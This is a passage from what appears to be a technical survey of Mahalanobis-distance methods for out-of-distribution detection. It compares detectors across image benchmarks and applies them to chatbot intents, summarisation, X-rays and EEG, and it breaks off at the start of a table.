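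The table gives Kim and Yoon's AUROC and FPR95 results, averaged over all OOD sets. The ImageNet row is also averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B.

| ID data | Plain score | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 / 66.5 | 90.8 / 49.6 | 91.1 / 45.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 83.8 / 68.0 |
| ImageNet | 80.2 / 62.9 | 87.8 / 47.4 | 88.6 / 44.7 |

Most of the improvement over the plain score comes from scaling, and the variance term adds a smaller but consistent amount. The variance is a poor detector by itself, with an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. Adding it to the score raised AUROC by 0.3 points on the ViT-B and by 1.2 on each of the other two networks. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain on the ViT-B to its having 768 features for 1,000 classes, too few for all the class means to be equally far apart.

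The weight $\alpha$ needs tuning. On ImageNet, Kim and Yoon chose values between 0.05 and 0.1 using validation images from one of the OOD sets. For the ResNet-50, raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A variant that uses a ratio instead of a weighted sum avoids the tuning and did slightly better on that network, with an FPR95 of 40.0% compared with 41.3%.

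Kim and Yoon also prove that ID inputs have a higher variance than OOD inputs under very strict conditions. With 1,000 classes, an OOD feature vector must be within about two degrees of perpendicular to every class mean, even in the idealised network. A near-OOD image that resembles one of the known classes would not meet that condition, so the evidence for MahaVar on such images comes from the experiments.

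### Adjusting the covariance for each input

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* changes the covariance matrix for every new input. Its premise is that outliers in the training data inflate the variance in some directions, which makes the distance less sensitive there. The method scales the input's feature vector to length one and projects it onto the residual space, which consists of the directions with the least variance. It then replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma - f_r f_r^\top$, where $f_r$ is the projection, and computes the distance to the nearest class mean as usual.

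Reducing the variance in the direction of the input is supposed to increase its distance, but the formula does this only for small deviations. Suppose the class mean has no component in the residual space, and let $p = f_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}f_r$ be the residual part of the squared distance. The adjustment changes it to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A value of 0.5 rises to 1, but a value of 100 becomes −1.01. The paper reports that $p$ is far above 1 on ImageNet. In that range, the adjustment nearly removes the residual deviation from the distance instead of amplifying it. The method then works much like a detector that ignores the residual space, and the previous section showed that ignoring this space can help on some networks.

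The results fit this reading. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for ImageNet, averaged over six OOD sets that differ from the ones Müller and Hein used.

| Network | Plain score | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 27.1 | 26.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| DeiT | 73.9 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 51.8 |
| Average | 58.4 | 49.7 |

More than four-fifths of the average gain comes from the ResNet-50. Much of that is due to scaling, since a Mahalanobis distance on scaled features lowered the ResNet-50's FPR95 to 60.4%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, calibration lowered the average FPR95 from 52.9% to 22.3%, but scaling the features alone lowered it to 27.4%. The scaled baseline apparently leaves out the within-class covariance that the full method uses, so the adjustment itself may contribute even less than these differences.

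## Comparison with softmax confidence and other detectors

For a large pre-trained image network, current evidence favours Mahalanobis++ as the first detector to try. For smaller convolutional networks, no score is reliably best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and softmax confidence is better than any distance-based score at finding in-distribution inputs that the network misclassifies. Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, OpenOOD, and much of it from researchers testing their own methods.

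### The ImageNet test and its OOD sets

OpenOOD's ImageNet test takes a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and uses held-out ImageNet images as ID inputs. The current version has five OOD sets:

- SSB-hard contains objects from categories that closely resemble ImageNet classes.
- NINCO contains photographs that people checked one by one for ImageNet objects.
- iNaturalist contains plants and animals.
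- Textures contains surfaces and patterns.
- OpenImage-O contains a wide variety of objects.

SSB-hard and NINCO count as near-OOD and the other three sets as far-OOD. Researchers usually report the average over all five, so the far-OOD sets make up three-fifths of it.

Müller and Hein point out that most of these sets contain some images of ImageNet classes. The test counts an error when a detector correctly accepts one of these images. Suppose 10% of an OOD set is really ID and detectors accept 95% of those images. A true FPR95 of 0% would then be measured as 9.5%, 10% as 18.5%, and 50% as 54.5%. Contamination makes good detectors look worse and narrows the gaps between detectors. NINCO, which Müller and Hein built with Bitterwolf, avoids this problem and is more reliable than the five-set average.

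### Nearest neighbours and ViM

The nearest-neighbour detector scales every feature vector to length one and finds the distance from a new input's vector to its $k$-th nearest training vector. The score is minus that distance. The squared distance between two vectors of length one at an angle $\theta$ is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the score depends only on the angle between them.

The nearest-neighbour detector requires no assumption about the shape of a class. If the feature vectors of trucks form two separate clumps, their mean lies in the empty space between them. At that mean, the Mahalanobis score is highest but the nearest-neighbour score is low. But the nearest-neighbour distance weights all directions equally, so it can miss a small deviation in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

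ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the features with the logits. It finds the subspace in which the training features vary most and takes the residual $r$, the part of a feature vector outside that subspace. The length of the residual, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that brings it to the scale of the logits, becomes the logit of an extra "unknown" class:

$$p(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\|r\|)}{\exp(\alpha\|r\|) + \sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

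Dividing this probability by its complement gives $\exp(\alpha\|r\| + E(x))$, where $E(x)$ is the energy. ViM therefore ranks inputs by

$$-E(x) - \alpha\|r\|$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual. If the energy score is 12 and the extra logit is 8, the unknown class gets a probability of 1.8%. If the residual grows until the extra logit is 14, the probability rises to 88%.

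ViM's residual covers low-variance directions like those that distinguished SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, ViM does not divide by the variance in each direction, so tiny eigenvalues cannot dominate its score.

### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein compared 16 scores on their 44 networks. The scores included GEN, which computes a generalised entropy from the largest class probabilities, and NNGuide, which weights the energy score by the input's similarity to its nearest training vectors. The table gives the mean FPR95 in percent over all networks and all five OOD sets.

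| Score | Computed from | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | logits | 53.0 |
| MSP | softmax | 52.7 |
| Maximum logit | logits | 49.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | features | 48.9 |
| NNGuide | logits and features | 44.8 |
| GEN | softmax | 43.6 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 42.5 |
| ViM | logits and features | 41.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | features | 41.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis with scaling | features | 38.9 |
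| Mahalanobis++ | features | 34.9 |

Müller and Hein were testing their own method, Mahalanobis++. Averaged over the five datasets, it had a lower FPR95 than the MSP and the energy score on all 44 networks, and the lowest of all 16 scores on 30 of them. ViM had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ on seven networks, by at most 3.2 points.

The plain Mahalanobis score beats the MSP by 10.2 points on average, but GEN beats the MSP by 9.1 points using only the softmax probabilities. Most of the MSP's disadvantage against the plain score therefore comes from keeping only the top probability. Mahalanobis++ improves further on the plain score by scaling the features.

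### Reversals behind the averages

The ranking of the detectors changes with the network and the OOD set. The table below gives FPR95 in percent, for a single OOD set where one is named and averaged over the five sets otherwise.

| Network and OOD set | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, SSB-hard | 63.8 | 47.8 | 82.3 | 75.7 | 81.4 | 62.0 |
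| SwinV2-B, NINCO | 48.2 | 38.3 | 57.2 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| SwinV2-B, iNaturalist | 21.1 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 72.0 | 95.9 | 67.8 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-L16, augreg | 40.2 | 29.4 | 50.6 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 23.9 |

On SSB-hard with SwinV2-B, the energy score beats Mahalanobis++ by 14 points, although Mahalanobis++ is better on the other four sets. Müller and Hein give results for each OOD set on two more networks, and Mahalanobis++ was not the best score for SSB-hard on either. SSB-hard may suit logit scores because its images resemble known classes so closely that their features lie near the class means, while their logits still show some uncertainty between classes. But contamination could also affect the comparison, so NINCO is a more reliable test of near-OOD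 performance.

The results in the two ResNet-50 rows depend heavily on the training recipe. On the contrastively trained network, even the MSP is over 40 points better than the plain Mahalanobis score. On the network with ordinary training, the plain Mahalanobis score is the best in the row, and the energy score accepts almost every OOD image.

Pre-training also affects the choice between Mahalanobis++ and the relative score with scaling. Müller and Hein tested seven ConvNeXt and DeiT3 networks, each with and without pre-training on the larger ImageNet. Without pre-training, the relative score with scaling had a lower FPR95 on NINCO than Mahalanobis++ for all seven networks, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. With pre-training, Mahalanobis++ was better for five of the seven.

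### CIFAR-100

The CIFAR-100 results of Müller and Hein cover eight networks. Five of them have pre-training on ImageNet, and the other three are smaller networks of the ResNet type. These are the averages of FPR95 in percent over six OOD sets:

| Score | Five pre-trained networks | Three ResNet-type networks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4 | 79.9 | 62.1 |
| Maximum logit | 41.9 | 79.2 | 55.9 |
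| Mahalanobis | 37.3 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| ViM | 35.4 | 77.7 | 51.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 36.5 | 74.7 | 50.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 27.6 | 71.7 | 44.1 |

Mahalanobis++ has the lowest average in both groups, but the choice of network matters more than the choice of score. Even the weakest score on the pre-trained networks accepts far fewer OOD images than the best score on the ResNet-type networks. On ImageNet too, MSP on the most accurate network, EVA02-L, has an FPR95 of 27.0%, while Mahalanobis++ averages 34.9% over all 44 networks. An operator who can change the network may gain more from doing so than from using a better detector.

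### Tests by other researchers

The 2023 OpenOOD results of Zhang and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because they predate Mahalanobis++ and NNGuide, and their ImageNet results come from a single ResNet-50.

Kim and Yoon repeated the OpenOOD protocol with newer detectors. They were promoting their own extension, MahaVar, so they had no particular reason to favour Mahalanobis++ over the other baselines. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent. The ImageNet column averages results from a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B, and the CIFAR columns use a ResNet-18.

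| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8 / 66.4 | 89.9 / 51.3 | 78.7 / 79.9 |
| Energy | 73.6 / 70.2 | 90.1 / 39.8 | 80.3 / 78.3 |
| GEN | 84.7 / 60.0 | 90.5 / 41.4 | 80.2 / 78.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.4 / 63.1 | 91.8 / 45.7 | 78.4 / 78.7 |
| ViM | 85.9 / 54.7 | 90.1 / 57.5 | 79.2 / 77.9 |
| NNGuide | 86.4 / 56.2 | 90.2 / 40.4 | 80.7 / 78.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8 / 47.4 | 90.8 / 49.6 | 82.8 / 70.3 |

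These results support using Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the energy score has the lowest FPR95 and nearest neighbours has the highest AUROC, so the best choice there depends on whether the operator cares more about performance when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted or across all thresholds.

Kim and Yoon also tested ASH and SCALE, which change the activations before computing the energy. ASH removes small activations and rescales the rest, while SCALE only rescales. They were the best detectors on the ResNet-50 but did worse on the transformers. ASH had an AUROC of 23.2% on Swin-B and 22.7% on ViT-B, so it usually gave OOD images higher scores than ID images. SCALE fell to 63.6% on Swin-B and 68.6% on ViT-B.

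The broadest independent study, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), is less favourable to Mahalanobis++. It compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The networks were a fine-tuned ViT and VGG-13, a small convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways. The study grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID images in CLIP's feature space, rather than sorting them into near and far by hand.

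They ranked the scores by AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. To compute it, one accepts inputs in order from highest score to lowest, records at each step the share of all inputs that are accepted failures, and averages these shares. When the failures are the same OOD images for every score, AUGRC gives the same ranking as AUROC.

For each setting, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then identified the group of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit were most often in this group for near-OOD images. For mid- and far-OOD images, the group more often included fDBD, which measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundary, and CTM, which compares the direction of a feature vector with that of a typical vector for each class. On the ViT, the best scores were mostly those, including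 ViM, that measure the part of a feature vector outside a subspace fitted to the training data.

Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the ViT ones, but it rarely reached the leading group. This conflicts with the CIFAR-100 results above. The networks, training methods and OOD sets all differ, and the study does not isolate which difference is responsible.

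On ImageNet, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 networks on eight OOD sets, for 376 combinations. Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of them, more often than any other score, while the plain Mahalanobis score was best in 6%. But when Mahalanobis++ was not the best, it could be far behind. They define a score's regret as its AUGRC minus that of the best score on the same network and OOD set. Multiplied by 1,000, the mean regret was 7.2 for Mahalanobis++ and 4.6 for NNGuide, the lowest of any single score.

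The two studies agree on modern architectures, and much of the difference between their averages comes from which networks they included. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest mean regret on the ViT-B/16 and DeiT models (1.1), the Swin models (2.2) and the ConvNeXt models (0.9), which make up 20 of the 47 networks. Its mean regret across all 47 was 7.2, so it must have averaged about 11.5 on the other 27. Sixteen of those 27 are ResNet-50s with different training recipes, whereas Müller and Hein included only four ResNets among their 44 networks.

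Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained linear classifiers on the fixed features of DINOv2 and CLIP, using the four small datasets. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest mean regret on far-OOD images, and ViM had the lowest on near-OOD images. This supports using a distance score for networks without fine-tuning, or ViM when the OOD images resemble known classes.

### Finding errors on known classes

A photograph of a cat that the network labels as a dog is a misclassified ID input. If the softmax probabilities were exact, the chance of an error would be one minus the MSP, and no other score could rank inputs better by their risk of error. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far an input is from the nearest class mean, scaled by the shared covariance. In the four-point example, the detector accepts (0, 0), where the two classes are equally likely, and rejects (2, 3), where the label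 is almost certain.

Experiments support this reasoning, even though real softmax probabilities are not exact. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared how well different scores separate correct from incorrect predictions on ID test images. GEN and the MSP were among the best for both VGG-13 and the ViT, and confidence outputs trained for the purpose also did well on VGG-13. Distance scores led only when the task was to find OOD images.

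The usual OOD test penalises a score for detecting the network's errors, because it counts every ID image as one the detector should accept, even those the network labels wrongly. Suppose a network is 80% accurate and a score ranks every correct prediction above every error. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector must accept three-quarters of the errors, along with any OOD images that score like typical errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this by comparing OOD images only with correctly labelled ID images, which may be one reason logit scores do better in their study.

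An operator who needs to catch both OOD inputs and likely errors can use a distance score for the first and the MSP or GEN for the second. If each check rejects 2.5% of ID inputs, together they reject at most 5%. The operator can also tell why an input was rejected, which matters because an unfamiliar input may need a new class, while an uncertain one may only need a second opinion on its label.

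### Combining softmax and distance scores

Combining scores is promising because different scores make different mistakes. ViM and NNGuide combine the energy score with the features, and MahaVar adds the spread of the GDA logits to Mahalanobis++.

Besides the class-blind version described earlier, Kamoi and Kobayashi combined ODIN with the full detector of Lee and colleagues, which uses the distance to the nearest class mean. They added ODIN's score as another input to the logistic regression that weights the layers. The table gives the AUROC in percent for LSUN scenes when the weights came from SVHN examples.

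| Network and ID data | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 84.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 98.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 43.4 | 51.9 |

Adding ODIN improved the Mahalanobis detector on all four networks, including on Tiny ImageNet. The gain exceeded 12 points on two of the networks. In the last row, however, combining two detectors near or below chance still produced one near chance. The gain also depends on the examples used to fit the weights. When the weights were fitted on Tiny ImageNet and the detector was tested on SVHN, adding ODIN left the ResNet for CIFAR-10 at 96.3%.

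Kamoi and Kobayashi do not recommend adding ODIN to the Mahalanobis detector for detecting adversarial images. Attacks change the softmax output directly, and the combined detector was less reliable against attacks that were not in its fitting data.

COMBOOD, the detector of Rajasekaran and colleagues, adds two distance scores without fitted weights. One part is the nearest-neighbour distance on scaled last-layer features. The other is a Gaussian density fitted to the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer, which give some information about earlier layers and about magnitude. The total is

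$$-\sqrt{n}\,\log d_k + \log p(v)$$

where $d_k$ is the nearest-neighbour distance, $n$ is the dimension of the feature space, and $p(v)$ is the Gaussian density of the extreme values $v$.

On CIFAR-10, COMBOOD raised the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 90.6% to 91.1% on near-OOD images and from 93.0% to 94.6% on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 82.4% to 85.9% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 80.2% to 78.8%. The Gaussian part alone reached only 70.8% on the CIFAR-100 near-OOD images. COMBOOD sums its parts' scores without fitted weights, so it needs no OOD examples but cannot reduce the influence of a part that works badly.

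### Choosing a score

The best score depends on the network, so it would help to predict it from ID data alone. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network's features to shrink towards their class means while the means spread out evenly. They fitted a model on VGG-13 networks and used it to choose a shortlist of about eight scores for each ResNet-18 from these measurements. The shortlist's mean regret was 0.93 on near, 0.88 on mid and 0.50 on far images, compared with 2.08, 3.56 and 2.57 for the best single score.

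Those figures are for the best member of each shortlist, which an operator cannot identify without OOD examples. Random shortlists of the same size had regrets of only 1.46, 1.38 and 1.43. On the 47 ImageNet networks, the recommended shortlists had a mean regret of 1.05 and random ones 1.25, so the measurements added little and cannot yet replace testing on OOD examples.

The choices below are starting points and assume that the operator has the training features, except where noted in the table. Any available OOD examples should include at least one kind that was not used to choose or fit the score.

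| Network | Inputs to detect | Data available | Score to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pre-trained ConvNeXt, Swin or ViT | near-OOD or far-OOD | ID data only | Mahalanobis++ |
| ViT whose feature lengths vary little | near-OOD or far-OOD | ID data only | plain Mahalanobis or ViM |
| ConvNeXt or DeiT3 trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | near-OOD | ID data only | relative Mahalanobis with scaling |
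| Fixed DINOv2 or CLIP features with a linear classifier | near-OOD | ID data only | ViM |
| Fixed DINOv2 or CLIP features with a linear classifier | far-OOD | ID data only | Mahalanobis++ |
| ResNet-50 | near-OOD or far-OOD | ID data only | NNGuide, with low confidence because results depend on the training recipe |
| ResNet-50 | near-OOD or far-OOD | ID data and OOD examples | the best of NNGuide, fDBD, SCALE and Mahalanobis++ on the examples |
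| Small convolutional network trained from scratch | near-OOD | ID data only | energy or maximum logit, with Mahalanobis++ as the alternative for many classes |
| Small convolutional network trained from scratch | far-OOD | ID data only | NNGuide or fDBD |
| Any network | near-OOD or far-OOD | class probabilities only | GEN |
| Any network | near-OOD or far-OOD | ID data and several kinds of OOD example | a fitted combination of a distance and a softmax score |
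| Any network | errors on ID inputs | class probabilities only | MSP or GEN |

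## Using the score on text and medical data

The Mahalanobis score needs only feature vectors, so it can also be used on text, X-rays and brain recordings. However, a text classifier produces several vectors for the same sentence that could be used for the score, and a text generator has no classes to fit the Gaussians to. In medical data, unfamiliar inputs often come from a changed device or setting, and some of these changes move inputs closer to the class means than clean inputs are.

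### Out-of-scope requests to a chatbot

A chatbot's classifier sorts each request by intent, such as asking for the weather or sending a text message. Requests that match no known intent are out of scope, and the chatbot should reject them. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on thousands of requests from each of several collections. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent, averaged over ten runs.

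| Dataset | Known intents | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 97.1 / 12.5 | 98.4 / 7.3 |
| ROSTD | 12 | 99.3 / 1.8 | 99.8 / 1.0 |
| ROSTD, coarse intents | 3 | 99.2 / 1.7 | 99.8 / 0.7 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 95.3 / 18.2 | 97.6 / 11.2 |

The Mahalanobis score was better than the MSP on every dataset, but only by 0.5 to 2.3 points of AUROC, because the MSP of a fine-tuned transformer is already a strong detector. With a small convolutional network in place of RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis score was worse on SNIPS, at 87.1% compared with 93.7% for the MSP. The two networks arrange the classes differently. On CLINC150, RoBERTa's class means were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average similarity of 0, compared with 0.35 for the convolutional network.

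Many of the remaining errors involved requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector also accepted requests to read them. Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 came from wrong labels in the test set.

Rejecting OOD requests also gets harder as a chatbot is trained on more intents. Talur and colleagues trained on growing subsets of CLINC150 and found that increasing the number of intents from 3 to 20 reduced the distance from an OOD request to the nearest class mean by 20%. A threshold that worked for the smaller chatbot would therefore accept more OOD requests in the larger one.

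*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) gives each intent several clusters, each with its own radius. It accepts a request if the distance to any cluster centre is no more than that cluster's radius. The distance accounts for the variance of each feature but not correlations between features. Unlike a shared covariance, separate radii allow for intents with unequal spread, but each radius has to be estimated from fewer examples.

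### Choosing the vector for a sentence

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every layer produces one vector per token. BERT and RoBERTa add a classification token at the start of the text and compute the class scores from its vector in the last layer. The Mahalanobis score usually uses this same vector.

In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) compared it with averages over tokens and layers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four datasets for classifying sentiment, question types or newsgroup topics, and took most of the OOD texts from other tasks.

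| Score and feature vector | Average AUROC, % |
|---|---|
| MSP | 91.7 |
| Mahalanobis, classification token, last layer | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, all tokens, last layer | 97.0 |
| Mahalanobis, classification token, all layers | 97.4 |
| Mahalanobis, all tokens, all layers | 99.3 |

Averaging over both tokens and layers helped much more than either step alone. But further tests showed that the gain came mainly from detecting changes in style. For a sentiment classifier trained on single sentences from film reviews, averaging over both raised the AUROC against longer IMDB reviews from 69.9% to 97.6%. Against out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, it raised the AUROC only from 97.6% to 97.9%, and against unseen news topics from 83.4% to 83.8%.

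Text length may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a sentence's length from its vector. The classifiers were 91.3% accurate with the full average, but only 48.6% accurate with the classification token. A detector that uses the full average can therefore reject a review for being long, even if the sentiment classifier would have labelled it correctly.

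### Text generation without classes

Summarisation and translation models produce text instead of a class label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo et al., 2022) therefore fits a single Gaussian to all the training inputs. Each input's feature vector is the average of its token vectors in the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. The paper fits another Gaussian to the reference outputs, using vectors from the decoder, which writes the output.

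Their relative score again uses $R(z)$, the squared distance to the Gaussian fitted to the training data minus the squared distance to a background Gaussian. With only one group, a background fitted to the same training data would be identical to the first Gaussian, and $R(z)$ would be zero for every input, so Ren and colleagues fit the background to a broad collection of web text instead.

In the class-based version, the total variance in any direction is at least as large as the variance within classes. This isn't guaranteed with an outside background, because a web corpus may vary less than the training data in some directions. Suppose the training texts have variance 4 in one direction, the background texts have variance 1, and both means are zero. An offset of $y$ in that direction then contributes $y^2/4 - y^2 = -0.75y^2$ to $R(z)$, so the further out the input lies, the more familiar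 it appears.

A single Gaussian also does not capture the structure within the training data, so, like the class-blind distance, it can rate a text as typical when it falls between groups of news articles on different subjects.

Ren and colleagues used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. They compared the score mainly with perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the tokens it generates. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

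| OOD texts | Perplexity | Input, plain | Input, relative | Output, plain | Output, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4 | 65.1 | 82.8 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 66.5 | 79.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Reddit stories | 90.9 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Chat dialogues (SAMSum) | 85.1 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 |

Perplexity was worse than chance at detecting the CNN and Daily Mail articles as out-of-distribution, because the model gave its summaries of them higher probabilities than its summaries of BBC articles. The distance between output vectors separated the two sources well.

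The background corpus can also be used to train a simpler detector, a logistic regression that separates the BBC inputs from the web text. It reached 99.7% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 82.8% for the relative score on the same input vectors. The relative score, however, was better at placing other news articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues, which is useful when a system should still summarise unfamiliar news but refuse dialogues.

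On translation from English to French, the relative score computed on inputs had an AUROC of at least 79.8% on eight of nine test sets. On the ninth, which contained legal texts, the AUROC was 38.9%. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well. Accepting them counts as an error in this test, but an operator would probably want those translations.

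Distance and perplexity measure different things. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and computed Kendall's rank correlation between the ratings and each score. On BBC articles, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the relative score on outputs. On four datasets together, three of them OOD, it was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the relative score and 0.415 for the sum of their percentile ranks. The distance is therefore most useful for judging quality when the source of the inputs may have changed.

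### Averaging tokens and newer work on hidden states

Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide unusual tokens. *AP-OOD* gives an example in which every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

The method learns several directions and, for each one, averages the text's tokens, giving more weight to those that point along it. It then adds up the squared differences between these averages and those of the training corpus. With equal weights and as many directions as features, this sum can equal the Mahalanobis distance.

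On PEGASUS trained on the same BBC articles, the learned averages lowered the mean FPR95 over four OOD sets from 39.7% to 4.7% for input vectors, and from 41.5% to 16.3% for output vectors. The main comparison leaves out the relative score. The plain score did much worse on outputs than Ren and colleagues reported, with an AUROC of 62.7% instead of 94.4% on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The two papers' results for input vectors were much closer, at 69.0% and 65.1%. The evidence for output distances is therefore less settled than the earlier table suggests.

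Recent work applies similar distances to the hidden states of large language models, often to detect false statements instead of unfamiliar inputs. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that distances for whole outputs had performed poorly. It measures the distance of each token at each layer, averages over tokens, and trains a supervised model on the layer scores. It reports results that match or beat the best existing methods. Unlike the original score, this method needs examples of good and bad outputs for training.

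*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) still includes the simpler version among the estimators it compares. This version averages the hidden states of the generated tokens, measures the distance from that average to a single training mean for each task, and subtracts a background distance fitted to a general corpus. Other estimators in the comparison combine the rank of the distance with the rank of a probability-based score, much as Ren and colleagues did.

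### Chest X-rays and the best layer

The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) observes that the Mahalanobis score tends to detect changes of context well and new classes poorly. Even for changes of context, how well the score works depends on which layer's features it uses. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In one test, the training images showed no medical devices and the OOD images showed pacemakers. In the other, the training images came only from men and the OOD images came from women.

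The score was computed after every operation in the network, with a separate covariance for each class. The table gives AUROCs in percent for a ResNet-18.

| Score | Pacemakers | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Equal-weight sum over layers | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| Same sum without the last layer | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Best single point in the network | 75.1 | 72.2 |

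The last layer was barely better than chance at detecting OOD images, and leaving it out of the sum improved the result by six to seven points. Detection worked best after the network's 51st operation for pacemakers and after its 44th for patients of a sex not seen in training. Anthony and Kamnitsas used the OOD images to find both of these positions. Artificial grey squares were easiest to detect in earlier layers.

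They propose running four detectors, one for each section of the network, and rejecting an image if any of them does. This gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD images) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. The 71.4% is an upper bound because the thresholds were tuned on both OOD sets. The false alarms of the four detectors add up, so each needs a looser threshold than a single detector would and therefore detects fewer OOD images.

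### Moving a classifier to a new domain

A network with general enough features can serve a new domain without retraining. Bolluyt and Comaniciu use fixed CLIP models and fit new class means and a shared covariance to labelled images from the new domain. They use the nearest mean both to classify inputs and to detect out-of-distribution ones. The statistics take up 2 to 6 megabytes per domain, so one network can serve many tasks.

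Their hardest test used MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of tumours. The three classes were breast-cancer images of dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and background tissue. Matching the images to written class names, as CLIP models usually do, was 22% to 31% accurate. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was 81% to 84% accurate. The table gives the AUROC in percent for near-OOD images from other parts of the collection.

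| Network | Euclidean | Plain Mahalanobis | Low-variance directions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 60.0 | 88.1 | 88.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| MetaCLIP2 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 88.1 |

On these images, nearly all the improvement over Euclidean distance comes from the ordinary covariance. Dropping low-variance directions, the step that Bolluyt and Comaniciu added, contributes at most about one point, compared with about 5 to 8 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet. Their OOD comparison covers only these three distances, so it does not show whether nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis++ would do better in a new domain.

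### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained one classifier to recognise abnormal recordings in the TUAB dataset and another to diagnose dementia in the CAUEEG dataset. They then altered clean test segments to imitate accidental errors, such as using the wrong sampling rate or mixing up the electrodes.

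The Mahalanobis score used features averaged over time, with the class means and shared covariance fitted to validation data. The table gives AUROCs in percent for some of the alterations. SITN, the strongest detector on TUAB, converts each segment into noise with a separate generative model and tests whether the noise is Gaussian.

| Alteration | MSP, TUAB | Mahalanobis, TUAB | Mahalanobis, CAUEEG | SITN, TUAB |
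|---|---|---|---|---|
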